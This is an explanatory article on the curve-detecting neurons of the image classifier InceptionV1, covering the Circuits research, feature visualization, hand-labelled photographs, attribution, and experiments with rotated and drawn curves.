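# Curve detectors in image classifiers: rotated copies of one feature and the circle of orientations

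## What are curve detectors, and what is an orientation circle?

Curve detectors are neurons in image-recognition networks that respond to curved lines and edges in a particular orientation. Researchers have studied them most closely in InceptionV1, an image classifier that a Google-led team built in 2014. One layer of that network contains ten curve detectors, each responding most strongly to curves of a different orientation. They otherwise behave so similarly that they look like rotated copies of a single detector. Together they cover most of the orientations a curve can have.

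Ten curve detectors, out of several thousand neurons, have a literature of their own because curves are easy to draw and measure. This made them a good test of whether anyone can say, with evidence, what one part of a neural network does. More recently, researchers have also used them to test whether a family of similar neurons represents many features or one.

### The network and its early layers

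InceptionV1 takes a colour image 224 pixels on a side and assigns a probability to each of 1,000 categories, such as "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog". Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) presented it in *Going deeper with convolutions* as GoogLeNet, their entry in that year's ImageNet competition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the competition supplied about 1.2 million of them for training. Seven versions of the network, with their predictions combined, won the classification contest. The correct category was missing from their five best guesses for 6.67% of the test images. None of the labels marked curves, so the network's curve detectors are a by-product of learning to sort photographs.

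Most of the network's 22 layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. The network slides each filter across the layer's input and, at every position, multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. Each filter produces a channel, which is a map of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The weights are the same at every position, so researchers usually count the entire channel as one neuron, which saves a great deal of work. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, a study of an older classifier called AlexNet, measured only the units at the centre of each convolutional layer, because the others repeat them elsewhere in the image. Neuroscientists can't take this shortcut, because a brain needs separate cells for separate places.

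At a given position, a neuron first computes a weighted sum

*z* = *b* + *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + …

where the *a*'s are values from the previous layer, the *w*'s are the filter's weights and *b* is a constant. This sum is the pre-activation. The network then applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces *z* by max(0, *z*): positive values pass unchanged and negative values become zero. A neuron at −200 and a neuron at −1 therefore look identical to the next layer, although the first was nowhere near firing and the second nearly did.

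A neuron's receptive field at one position is the part of the image that can affect it there. Receptive fields widen with depth because each layer combines values that each already summarize a patch of the image. The widths in the table follow from the filter sizes and strides that Szegedy and colleagues list. The first five layers, which researchers call early vision, contain 1,056 neurons.

| Layer | Positions | Neurons | Widest receptive field | Typical features |
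|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112 × 112 | 64 | 7 pixels | edges, colour contrasts |
| conv2d1 | 56 × 56 | 64 | 11 pixels | edges, with less regard to exact position |
| conv2d2 | 56 × 56 | 192 | 19 pixels | short lines, tiny curves |
| mixed3a (3a) | 28 × 28 | 256 | 59 pixels | early curves, small circles |
| mixed3b (3b) | 28 × 28 | 480 | 91 pixels | the ten main curve detectors, object boundaries |

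From 3a onwards, each layer runs filters of several sizes side by side and stacks their outputs. In 3b, the branch with 5 × 5 filters supplies 96 of the 480 neurons. Gorton (2024) notes in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* that earlier work found the curve detectors concentrated in that branch.

### A curve that turns

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that the ten neurons in 3b respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. A window 91 pixels wide fits a little over a quarter of a circle that size, so the stimulus is an arc, like a piece of the rim of a plate.

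Suppose the arc begins as an arch, like a rainbow, and turns slowly clockwise. At the start, one of the ten neurons is close to its maximum, and a few degrees of rotation barely change its response. With further rotation, its response falls while a second neuron's rises, and for a while both are active. After a quarter-turn, the arc resembles a closing bracket, and the first neuron is inactive while others respond. After half a turn, the arc is a bowl, the shape least like the one that activates the first neuron most. The arc then passes through the shape of an opening bracket and becomes an arch again, and the first neuron fires again.

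Ten neurons spaced evenly around the circle would be 36 degrees apart. The real neurons are spaced unevenly, so activity passes less smoothly from one to the next as a curve rotates.

Olah and colleagues used the term "curve detector" only for neurons that respond to a curve itself, near one orientation. The term excludes the many neurons that use curves to detect larger shapes, such as circles, spirals or S-shapes, and those that respond to related features, such as straight lines and sharp corners.

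### Why curves need the full circle

The orientation of an arc is the direction in which it bulges, measured as an angle from 0 to 360 degrees. Because 0 and 360 degrees are the same orientation, the orientations form a circle, called the orientation circle. The distance between two orientations is the shorter way around this circle, so arcs at 359 degrees and 1 degree differ by 2 degrees, and no two orientations differ by more than 180 degrees. Each of the ten neurons has a neighbour on both sides because the orientations form a circle.

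A straight line looks the same after a 180-degree turn about its middle, so its distinct orientations cover only half a turn. An arc needs a full turn to look the same again, because a half-turn switches the sides its inside and outside are on, turning a rainbow shape into a bowl shape. This difference is harder to see in flatter arcs. A short stretch of a very large circle is nearly straight, so it is hard to tell apart from its half-turned copy.

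The network's neurons reflect these symmetries. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) lists the line and edge detectors of InceptionV1 as families whose orientations repeat every 180 degrees, and mentions detectors for hatched textures that repeat every 90. Neurons that respond to one colour on one side and the opposite colour on the other need the full 360 degrees, because a half-turn swaps the colours. A complete circle looks the same at every rotation, so it has no orientation to detect.

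### The Circuits project and the dispute behind it

The work on curve detectors came out of Circuits, a series of short articles by a core team at OpenAI that began with *Zoom In* in the online journal Distill in March 2020. Chris Olah had started explaining neurons in InceptionV1 through their weights in 2018, and Nick Cammarata later studied the curve detectors in detail. An article on the behaviour of the curve detectors followed later in 2020, and one on rotated and otherwise transformed copies of features came out that December. In January 2021, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues published *Curve Circuits*, in which they examined how the network builds its curve detectors and constructed a set of artificial ones by hand.

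The series uses terms defined in *Zoom In*. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve at a certain angle. The network may represent a feature with a single neuron or, more generally, with a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. *Zoom In* also made three claims that it labelled speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks, that circuits can be studied rigorously, and that similar features and circuits arise in different networks.

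Many researchers doubted the first of these, at least for features said to be encoded by a single neuron. As early as the 1950s, neuroscientists found cells that fired selectively for dots on a contrasting background, or for lines of one orientation and width. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) connects those findings with the "single neuron doctrine", the hypothesis that individual sensory neurons encode individually meaningful features. But artificial networks don't have to encode features this way. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explains that one can describe the activations of a purely linear network in any set of coordinates, and the individual neurons are only one choice. The ReLU may give neurons a special status because it acts on each of them separately, but networks still often learn features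 that don't line up with single neurons.

Experiments gave conflicting evidence on whether individual neurons detect objects. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) compared each neuron in a scene classifier with 1,825 visual concepts. Neurons in the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, even though the network was trained without object labels. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined AlexNet and selected neurons in other networks, including GoogLeNet, and concluded that hidden layers contain no object detectors.

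Much of this conflict is about what to measure. One earlier method took the 60 images that excited a neuron most and counted how many showed the same thing. If 50 of them showed lamps, the neuron scored 0.83 and qualified as a lamp detector. Gale and colleagues also measured how many of *all* the lamps the neuron responded to, and how often it responded to things that were not lamps. The most selective neurons did badly by that standard. This objection is serious for anyone who identifies a neuron from the images that excite it most. But it concerns whole objects and mostly late layers, and it leaves open whether an early neuron can detect something as simple as a curve.

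That is roughly why the Circuits team chose curves. Hardly anyone disputes that networks contain edge detectors, but claims about detectors for ears or faces are often met with scepticism. Olah and colleagues placed curve detectors on the boundary between the two.

They also conceded that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of stimulus. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons make circuits hard to interpret because, if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations. The team suspected that the cause was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of them. If so, counting a network's neurons does not give the number of its features. They had found a neuron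 in a middle layer that detected cars, and in the next layer the car feature was spread over several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. Later layers can separate the two as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

### Four claims, and two more

It is fairly easy to show that when a curve detector fires strongly, there is usually a curve in that part of the image. The 2020 article on the ten neurons went further and made four claims, which it called causality, generality, purity and family.

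Causality is the claim that the neurons detect curves themselves, rather than something correlated with curves. For example, a neuron that detected clock faces would fire for many curves without being a curve detector. Generality is the claim that the neurons respond to a wide variety of curves, across a wide range of radii and largely regardless of cosmetic attributes such as colour, brightness and texture.

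The purity claim is that the neurons are not polysemantic and have no meaningful secondary function. Curve detectors do respond weakly to edges and angles, but the article did not count this against purity because it treated those responses as a natural extension of the way the network detects curves. Finally, the family claim is that the neurons collectively span all orientations of curves, which could be false even if every neuron were a perfect detector.

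The December 2020 article by Olah and colleagues described the ten neurons as at least approximately equivariant to rotation, meaning that rotating the image has the same effect as shifting each neuron's activation to the next neuron. This is a stronger claim than saying that the neurons cover every orientation. Ten neurons could cover the whole orientation circle but differ in strength, width or spacing, and then no simple reordering of their activations would match a rotation of the image.

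The other claim is that the family forms a manifold, here a continuous closed curve that the layer's activations trace as the stimulus turns. Gorton had already found curve detectors beyond the original ten. She trained a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and some of those directions were curve detectors at orientations in the gaps between the neurons. Two years later, *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026) argued that the basic object is a single continuous curve manifold from which all the familiar curve neurons read, rather than a list of detectors of any length.

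## What do optimized images and photographs show about one curve detector?

Researchers can learn what a neuron responds to by optimizing an image to make it fire, or by collecting photographs that already do. The Circuits team optimized images for the curve detectors, then studied photographs in detail for only one of them, neuron 379 in layer 3b (3b:379). They studied one neuron because part of the work was manual, and they expected the main findings to hold for the other nine.

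### Growing an image from noise

Feature visualization starts from random noise and changes the pixels until a chosen neuron fires strongly. Call the image *x* and the neuron's activation *f*(*x*). A program can compute the gradient ∂*f*/∂*x*, which gives, for every pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel became a little brighter. It then changes all the pixels at once:

*x* ← *x* + η ∂*f*/∂*x*

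Here η sets the size of the step. The program then computes a gradient for the new image and takes another step, while the network's weights stay fixed. This method finds only a local maximum, an image that no small change improves, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes. A very different image might excite the neuron more.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, found that the plain version of this procedure doesn't work because it produces noise and fine repetitive patterns that excite the network strongly but mean nothing to a person. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network err. The researchers did not fully understand the patterns, but they traced part of the cause to layers that move their filters several pixels at a time, which leaves a checkerboard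 in the gradient.

They used two remedies. Before each step they randomly shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5% and rotated it by up to 5 degrees, so that only patterns that survive such changes could build up. They also represented the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies and adjusted the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels, on a scale that kept fine detail from swamping broad shapes. Most of their images took 2,560 steps.

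A single run gives a single image, and a neuron with two unrelated preferences might show only one of them. To guard against this, the researchers optimized several images together and added a diversity term, which rewards the images for differing from one another. For each image, they took the responses of a layer and computed a table called a Gram matrix, whose entries are

*G*ᵢⱼ = Σ *A*ᵢ(*p*) *A*ⱼ(*p*), summed over all positions *p*

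where *A*ᵢ(*p*) is the value of channel *i* at position *p*. An entry is large when two channels fire in the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, the table records which patterns occur together but not where in the image they occur. The diversity term compares the tables of every pair of images *a* and *b*:

*C* = − Σ (*G*ₐ · *G*_b) / (|*G*ₐ| |*G*_b|), summed over all pairs *a* ≠ *b*

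The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two tables, which equals 1 when one table is a scaled copy of the other. The program maximizes the neuron's activation and *C* together, so it searches for images that all excite the neuron but have different shapes and textures.

The diversity term does expose mixed neurons. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert applied it to the polysemantic neuron that responds to cats and cars, the optimized images showed cats, foxes and cars. Another neuron, in layer 4a, at first seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some of its images had no eyes and one had edges that curved the other way, so the researchers concluded that it mostly detected fur.

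Every image optimized for the curve detectors showed a curve, with or without the diversity term. The Circuits team took this as strong evidence that the neurons are not polysemantic in the usual sense of responding about equally to different kinds of stimulus. The method could still miss a much weaker second response, because the optimization is unlikely to produce an image around it. The diversity term can also cause the opposite error, because rewarding differences between images is known to introduce unrelated objects, such as eyes.

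### Why the team saw a causal link

Many of the photographs that excite 3b:379 most are of clocks. These photographs alone can't show whether the neuron responds to the curved rim, the numerals or the hands, because they nearly always appear together. Optimization can separate them because it starts from noise, which contains no clocks, and a pattern grows only if it raises the neuron's activation. If the neuron depended on numerals, something like numerals should appear. Olah and colleagues therefore argued that feature visualization establishes a causal link between curves and the neuron's firing.

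The optimized image supports the fairly narrow claim that a curve at the right orientation is enough to make the neuron fire. It doesn't show that curves are what makes the neuron fire in photographs, or that nothing else makes it fire. The techniques used to reduce noise also shape the image, so not everything in it comes from the neuron.

The orientation of the curve almost certainly reflects the neuron rather than the method. The random shifts and rotations were the same for every neuron, and a rotation was as likely to go clockwise as anticlockwise, so they can't explain why one neuron's image contains an arch and another's a bowl. The source of the colours is less certain. The optimized images have bright, opposite hues on the two sides of the curve, which the Circuits team read as a preference for a change of colour at the boundary. The neurons may well have such a preference, but Olah,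 Mordvintsev and Schubert got quite different images when they changed how the program handled correlations between colours, so the hues may be so vivid partly because of the method.

### Combing

The optimized images also show short lines sticking out from the curve at right angles, on both its inner and outer sides, like the teeth of a comb. The Circuits team called this combing and found it in curve detectors from many networks, including some trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes. They also cited weak evidence from biology. When another team ran a similar procedure on a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex, one of the most effective stimuli was a circular shape with lines protruding outward.

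The simplest explanation for combing is that curves in the modern world often have perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks along the rim of a clock face. A related suggestion is that combing lets curve detectors help to detect fur. That would be a secondary function, so it matters for the purity claim.

Contrast might also explain combing. Curves of the wrong orientation lower the neuron's pre-activation most, so the neuron may respond best when the orientation changes sharply between the curve and its surroundings. A perpendicular line gives a bigger change than a plain background does.

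The team's last suggestion was that combing, the detector's response to perpendicular lines, is only a side effect of a convenient way to build the detector. A curve detector has to distinguish a single curve from a texture of many parallel lines, so parallel lines beside the curve should lower its value, but only by a limited amount. The network could do this by giving the curve detector a small positive input from detectors of perpendicular lines. In the second layer, a line in one orientation suppresses the detectors for lines at right angles to it. Parallel lines beside the curve would therefore suppress the perpendicular detectors and reduce their input to the curve detector, whose value could fall by no more than the amount they had been adding.

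Detectors for straight lines and nearly every shape detector the network builds from lines also show combing. This counts somewhat against the explanation based on spokes and clock marks, which belong to round objects, and fits the side-effect explanation better. The team did not favour any explanation, and left open whether combing persists in networks that resist adversarial examples.

### Photographs at every level of activation

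An optimized image shows what excites a neuron most strongly. To see how 3b:379 responds to other inputs, the team tested it on pieces of ImageNet photographs, each the size of the neuron's receptive field. They recorded pre-activations to distinguish among inputs that don't make the neuron fire.

The neuron fired in 11% of cases, and its mean pre-activation was about −200, so it was often far from firing. Among the positive values, frequency falls exponentially as activation rises, so each equal increase in activation divides the frequency by the same factor. For example, if an increase of 100 halved the frequency, an activation of 1,000 would be about a thousand times rarer than one just above zero.

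The team then sorted random crops by pre-activation. The strongest activations came from curves that resembled the neuron's optimized image. Weak positive activations came from curves that were too flat, slightly turned or otherwise imperfect. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines and crops without any arc, along with some curves about 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. The most negative values came from curves turned further than that, so a curve in the wrong orientation lowers the neuron's value more than the absence of a curve does.

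To put numbers on this, Cammarata sorted more than 800 crops by hand without seeing the activations. The team had sampled a fixed number of crops from each band of activation 100 units wide. Random sampling would have turned up hardly any strong activations. He used four classes:

| Class | What the crop contains |
|---|---|
| Curve | a curve across most of the width, oriented much like the one in the neuron's optimized image |
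| Imperfect curve | a similar curve with at least one significant defect, such as flatness, an angle in the arc or a slightly wrong orientation |
| Unrelated | no curve |
| Opposing curve | a curve more than 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred orientation |

The classes separated cleanly by activation, with curves at the top of the range. Cammarata couldn't see the activations, so he couldn't have matched his labels to them. But he was one of the researchers who had proposed that the neuron detects curves, and nobody else labelled the images. The class definitions also refer to the optimized image, so the labels test whether photographs agree with that image, which is a useful check but not a fully independent one.

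### Rare strong firing and the figure of 55%

The clean separation comes from a sample that contains far more strong activations than ordinary photographs do. When the team weighted the classes by how often each level of activation occurs, strong activations were too rare to show on the plot. The neuron was silent or fired weakly on most crops, and only a small minority of those were classed as curves. But those crops were so numerous that, by this estimate, they included most of the curves.

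This is why the team gave no precision-recall curve, the usual summary of how well a detector works. Precision is the share of the detector's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it detects. Labelling errors can distort the measured recall. Suppose a million crops contain 1,000 curves of the right orientation and the neuron fires strongly for all of them, but the labeller wrongly sees a curve in 1% of the 890,000 crops where the neuron doesn't fire. That adds 8,900 false curves, so the measured recall is 1,000 out of 9,900, or about 10%, even though the neuron missed no real curves.

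The argument is sound, but a neuron that really missed 8,900 curves would give the same 10%. The team attributed the unfavourable estimate at least partly to labelling error and the rarity of curves, but could not tell from its labels how much was error. Gale and colleagues relied partly on recall in their case against object detectors, so a sceptic would look for a recall figure here, and it is missing. Having several people label a large sample of crops that did not activate the neuron could have reduced the uncertainty.

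The team instead measured contribution to expected value, which is each activation *a* multiplied by its probability *p*(*a*). These products sum to the neuron's average activation, so each one shows how much of the average comes from that level of activation. The invented figures below illustrate the measure for 1,000 crops, of which 110 make a neuron fire.

| Activation | Crops | Curves or imperfect curves among them | Total activation | Activation from curves |
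|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 890 | left out | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 80 | 16 | 4,000 | 800 |
| 200 | 25 | 14 | 5,000 | 2,800 |
| 600 | 5 | 5 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| All firing | 110 | 35 | 12,000 | 6,600 |

Only 35 of the 110 crops that make the neuron fire (32%) contain curves, but those crops supply 6,600 of the 12,000 units of activation (55%). The five strongest crops alone supply a quarter of the total. For the real neuron, curves and imperfect curves also accounted for 55% of the activation.

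Weighting crops by activation makes sense because the next layer multiplies the neuron's activation by a weight, so an activation of 600 has twelve times the direct effect of an activation of 50. Strong activations may matter even more, since some later operations keep only the largest value in a neighbourhood. However, the measure gives no weight to curves that don't activate the neuron, so it can't measure recall. And 55% is not high for a neuron that is supposed to have no meaningful secondary function, since by the hand labels, nearly half of its output came from crops without a suitable curve. The team thought these crops were labelling errors, or noisy images that made the neuron misfire.

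### Attribution and the curves that the labeller missed

To support that view, the team looked at why particular crops made the neuron fire. A pre-activation comes from a weighted sum, and attribution lists the terms of that sum separately, each an activation times a weight. For example, an early curve detector in 3a with an activation of 30 and a weight of 2 contributes 60, while a line detector with an activation of 20 and a weight of −1 contributes −20. 3b:379 has a 5 × 5 filter over the 256 neurons of 3a, so attribution gives 6,400 numbers for each crop.

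The numbers are not quite exact. Olah and colleagues note that the curve detectors are in a branch where a small intermediate layer first compresses the output of 3a. Multiplying the weights into and out of that layer gives a single weight from each 3a neuron to each curve detector, but this ignores the ReLU in between.

Because 6,400 numbers are hard to read, the team turned them into pictures. They optimized an image to activate the 3a neurons in proportion to the absolute values of the products. This produced a grey, partly transparent drawing of whatever had influenced 3b:379 in that crop. For the photographs that made the neuron fire, the drawings showed curves. The team takes this as evidence that a clock excites the neuron through its curved outline, and that the neuron is not a clock detector.

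The drawings also showed faint curves in many crops that had activated the neuron but that Cammarata hadn't classed as curves or imperfect curves. He had found such curves hard to judge because, after looking at hundreds of images of curves, he began to see afterimages and couldn't tell a faint curve from an illusion. The team concluded that 3b:379 was a "superhuman curve detector" in these cases.

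The image may well contain a faint curve, since people do miss faint edges, and attribution can point to a part of the crop where anyone can then look. But this method makes it too easy to explain away evidence against the hypothesis that the neuron detects curves. According to Olah and colleagues, the strong positive weights from an early curve detector to a later one in the same orientation are arranged in the shape of a curve. Multiplying activations by those weights picks out whatever lies along that curve and suppresses the rest. If a patch of gravel happened to contain a few edges in the right places, the resulting drawing would probably show a curve there too. Attribution explains why the neuron fired, but it can't distinguish a faint curve from something that only resembles one.

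This is made worse by the team's use of absolute values, because a line in the drawing may have lowered the neuron's value instead of raising it. The re-examination also concerned crops that had made the neuron fire. Faint curves of the right orientation in crops that did not make it fire would count against the neuron, so a fair correction would look for those as well. It would also need reviewers who had not seen the drawings and did not know which crops had made the neuron fire.

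The 55% figure doesn't depend on any of this, because it comes from the unrevised hand labels. The explanation of the other 45% does, and so does much of the photographic evidence for purity.

### What people learn from optimized images

In the same year, researchers in Tübingen began to test whether feature visualizations help people predict what excites a neuron. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) also studied InceptionV1. They showed participants images that excite a neuron very strongly and very weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would excite it more. Participants were right 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% of the time with photographs, while guessing would give 50%. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. Experts did no better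 than beginners.

So the optimized images were informative, but photographs were more informative. This held for most layers and for all the branches of the network's modules, including the curve detectors' 5 × 5 branch. The result counts against relying on optimized images alone, which the Circuits team did not do. In its study of 3b:379, the team wrote that nothing replaces looking at how a neuron responds to real images.

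Photographs must also be chosen and shown with care, especially for early layers. Borowski and colleagues scored whole photographs by a channel's average activation over all positions. For a curve detector, this favours a photograph with many small arcs over one with a single perfect curve. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a similar problem in a newer type of network. Early features there often respond to only a few patches of an image, or even one, so the full image gives little clue to what they detect. The paper therefore shows the patches alone, much as the Circuits team had shown crops.

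A second experiment tested whether optimized images reveal what causes a neuron to fire. If they do, they should help people predict the effect of hiding that cause. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two versions of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked people which version would still excite the neuron strongly. People were right 68% of the time with optimized images, 66% or 67% with photographs as a guide instead, and 60% with no guide. Always choosing the version that left the main object uncovered would have been right about 63% of the time.

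This weakens the case for feature visualization as a general guide to causes, but it bears only loosely on curve detectors. The experiment drew its neurons from two other branches and none from the 5 × 5 branch. The square was 90 pixels wide, almost the full width of a curve detector's receptive field, so it could hide a whole arc but couldn't reveal which part of the arc matters. The experiment also measured what people understood, and a curve can cause a neuron to fire whether or not anyone predicts it. In practice, though, someone has to identify what is in the image, which is easier with a plain curve than with most of what these images contain.

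### What a maximum can't show

Another objection is that an optimized image shows only what produces a neuron's peak response. A pattern that brings the neuron to 70% of its maximum may never appear. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the choice between two photographs for nine networks, and photographs were a better guide than optimized images for all of them. When they took the test photographs for two of the networks from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, accuracy with optimized images fell almost to chance.

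*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) turns the objection into a theorem. Suppose a rule predicts a function's values from only its highest and lowest values and the inputs that produce them. For any such rule, there is a function with those same extremes on which the prediction is wrong, for some input, by at least half the full range. Always guessing the midpoint would have no larger a worst-case error. The result covers neural networks in general, as well as piecewise linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute.

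The theorem shows that a maximum alone can't guarantee what a neuron does at intermediate activations, and the Circuits team had raised the same worry about its own optimized images. For 3b:379, the team also labelled 800 crops spanning the range of activations. As activation falls, these show curves giving way gradually to imperfect curves and then to other things. The theorem doesn't weaken this evidence, though the evidence does have the weaknesses of its labels.

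Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can fake its feature visualizations. They added a small circuit to the last layer of InceptionV1 that distinguished photographs from images being optimized. A neuron could then respond to feathers in photographs while its optimized image showed something unrelated, such as a doughnut. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. This matters to an auditor examining a network that someone else supplies. Nobody had a motive to plant false curves in a classifier from 2014, and the many photographs of curves that excite 3b:379 would be hard to explain if the curves had been planted.

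Their remaining test involves no tampering and is more worrying. They compared photographs of a class, such as cats, with an image optimized for the neuron for that class in the last layer. If the optimized image shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in the earlier layers as a photograph of a cat does. But through the first two thirds of the layers, its activations were only about as similar to those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of unrelated things were.

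Layer 3b is in that part of the network, but the test gives little evidence about images optimized for 3b itself. Geirhos and colleagues ran it only on the last layer, where the class labels give the right answer for each neuron. An image for the last layer passes through the whole network and has many chances to take an unusual route, while an image for 3b:379 passes through only four earlier layers. The attribution drawings show curves among the 3a neurons that drive 3b:379, which gives some reason to think that photographs take the expected route. A direct test would compare the activations in conv2d2 and 3a for an optimized curve and for photographed curves of the same orientation.

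More recent work has tried to make optimized images more like photographs. *VITAL* (2025) optimizes an image to match the distribution of real photographs' activations in intermediate layers, rather than to maximize activation, and gives more weight to features that matter to the neuron being studied. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that the hand-chosen rules earlier methods use to keep images natural may introduce biases of their own. The image with the highest activation also may not be the best one to show. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) optimized images for a model of human brain responses, and the clearest face it produced for a face-selective region did not have the highest activation.

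These problems matter less for curve detectors than for most neurons, because the Circuits team could also draw its own curves, without photographic backgrounds or optimizer noise, and measure the neuron's response.

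## How do the detectors respond when a curve is rotated or bent?

If ten neurons detect the same shape at ten orientations, rotating a single image should make them fire one after another. The Circuits team tested this with photographs, then with computer-drawn curves, which the team could bend as well as rotate. Olah noticed in mid-2018 that the curve neurons formed a family and ran early versions of these experiments, which he and Cammarata then developed together.

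### Rotating photographs

The team took photographs that strongly excite one detector, rotated them and recorded the responses of all ten detectors. A tuning curve plots a neuron's response against one property of the stimulus. The team made a joint tuning curve by plotting all ten responses on the same axes.

Each neuron's response formed a roughly bell-shaped bump around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing another started. A bump of this kind has approximately the form

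*r*(θ) = *A* exp(−*d*² / 2*s*²)

where *A* is the neuron's peak response, *d* is the distance around the orientation circle between θ and the preferred orientation, and *s* sets the width of the bump. To take invented numbers, suppose two neurons prefer 0 and 36 degrees and *s* is 20 degrees. At 0 degrees, the first neuron is at its peak and the second is at 20% of its own. At 18 degrees, both are at 67%, and at 36 degrees their roles are reversed.

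This result is evidence that the ten neurons detect the same thing. If one neuron fired for arches because it detected bridges, and another fired for bowl shapes because it detected crockery, an upside-down bridge shouldn't excite the crockery neuron. The team also chose each set of photographs to suit only one neuron, so the selection didn't favour the other nine.

The experiment doesn't show what that shared feature is. Rotating a photograph turns everything in it, so ten detectors for clocks at different orientations would produce the same ten bumps. It is also hard to change the radius of a curve in a photograph without changing anything else.

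### Drawing the curves

ImageNet contains almost every kind of curve, but the curves are not labelled by orientation or radius. The team therefore wrote a program that draws a curve with a given orientation and radius. Neuroscientists have long used drawn stimuli, and the team modelled its experiments on earlier studies of brain cells that respond to curvature.

Researchers still use drawn stimuli to test newer networks. *IRIS* (2026) uses striped patterns at 36 orientations to test vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. The paper gives the usual reason for choosing such patterns over photographs, that they allow precise control over a few properties while little else in the image varies.

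The Circuits team showed the results for each neuron as a heatmap. Each point stands for one drawing, and its colour shows the neuron's response. Orientation changes from left to right and radius increases from bottom to top, so tight curves are at the bottom and nearly straight ones are at the top.

Some of these plain drawings activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on ImageNet. The drawings that activated a neuron most had an orientation and curvature similar to those in its optimized image. Gorton later repeated the experiment and also reported responses in standard deviations, to show how unusual such strong responses are.

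An activation 24 standard deviations above the average is rare, but far less rare than it would be if activations followed a bell curve, where it would essentially never occur. 3b:379 fires in 11% of cases, and its positive activations become exponentially rarer as they get stronger. If the average positive activation is *m*, the average over all cases is 0.11*m* and the standard deviation is about 0.46*m*, so 24 standard deviations above the average is about 11*m*. The share of cases above that level is 0.11 × e⁻¹¹, or about 2 in a million. Since 3b has 784 positions, an activation that strong would occur roughly once in every 700 photographs.

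This estimate is rough because it assumes that the exponential decline continues at higher activations and that the standard deviation describes activations after the ReLU. Still, it suggests that photographs can also produce the response that the drawings did, though rarely.

### Why the active region is a triangle

In the heatmap, the drawings that excite a neuron fill a rough triangle, wide at the bottom and narrow at the top. The neuron therefore tolerates much more rotation in a tight curve than in a flat one.

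The team's explanation is geometric. A tight curve contains more orientations than a flat curve does. A complete circle contains every curve orientation, and a straight line contains none. A stretch of curve of length *L* on a circle of radius *R* turns through *L*/*R* radians, which gives these values for a stretch 100 pixels long:

| Radius | Angle the curve turns through |
|---|---|
| 30 pixels | 191° |
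| 60 pixels | 95° |
| 120 pixels | 48° |
| 480 pixels | 12° |
| straight line | 0° |

Suppose a neuron prefers arches. A curve with a radius of 30 pixels can rotate far from upright and still have a part that bulges upwards. A curve with a radius of 480 pixels bulges in almost the same direction along its whole length, so a small rotation stops it from matching.

No single number therefore describes how sharply a curve detector is tuned to orientation. The responses of two neighbouring neurons may overlap substantially for tight curves and leave a gap for flat ones. The triangle also doesn't close completely at the top, because a curve detector responds partially to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations. The team treated a straight edge as a curve of infinite radius.

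### Streaks in the heatmap

The triangle contains thin streaks, which the team called wisps, where a tiny change in orientation or radius moves the response by several standard deviations. People can barely see the difference between the drawings on either side of a streak.

The team concluded that curve detectors are fragile, and found the same problem in other neuron families, as early as the edge detectors of the second layer. These drawings varied in only two ways, whereas a colour image that fills a curve detector's receptive field consists of 91 × 91 × 3 = 24,843 numbers. The team thought that someone who could adjust all of them could probably find much more damaging changes. The team suggested studying adversarial images aimed at single early neurons, since researchers can trace everything that affects such a neuron back to the pixels.

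In the middle of the triangle, a neuron firing at 24 standard deviations still fires strongly after losing several of them. Near the edge, the same loss could stop it from firing. The streaks therefore only slightly weaken the claim that these neurons detect curves, but they are a reason not to infer a precise orientation or radius from one neuron's response.

Some of the streaking may come from the way the curves were drawn. A thin line with sharp edges falls on different pixels when it turns slightly, and several early layers move their filters more than one pixel at a time. Fine detail sampled this coarsely can look like a different pattern, an error called aliasing. *IRIS* uses stripes broad enough to avoid it. Redrawing the curves with softer edges, or shifting them by a pixel, would show how much of the streaking depends on the drawing. Even if much of it does, the same effect could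 occur in photographs, which are also made of pixels and often contain sharp edges.

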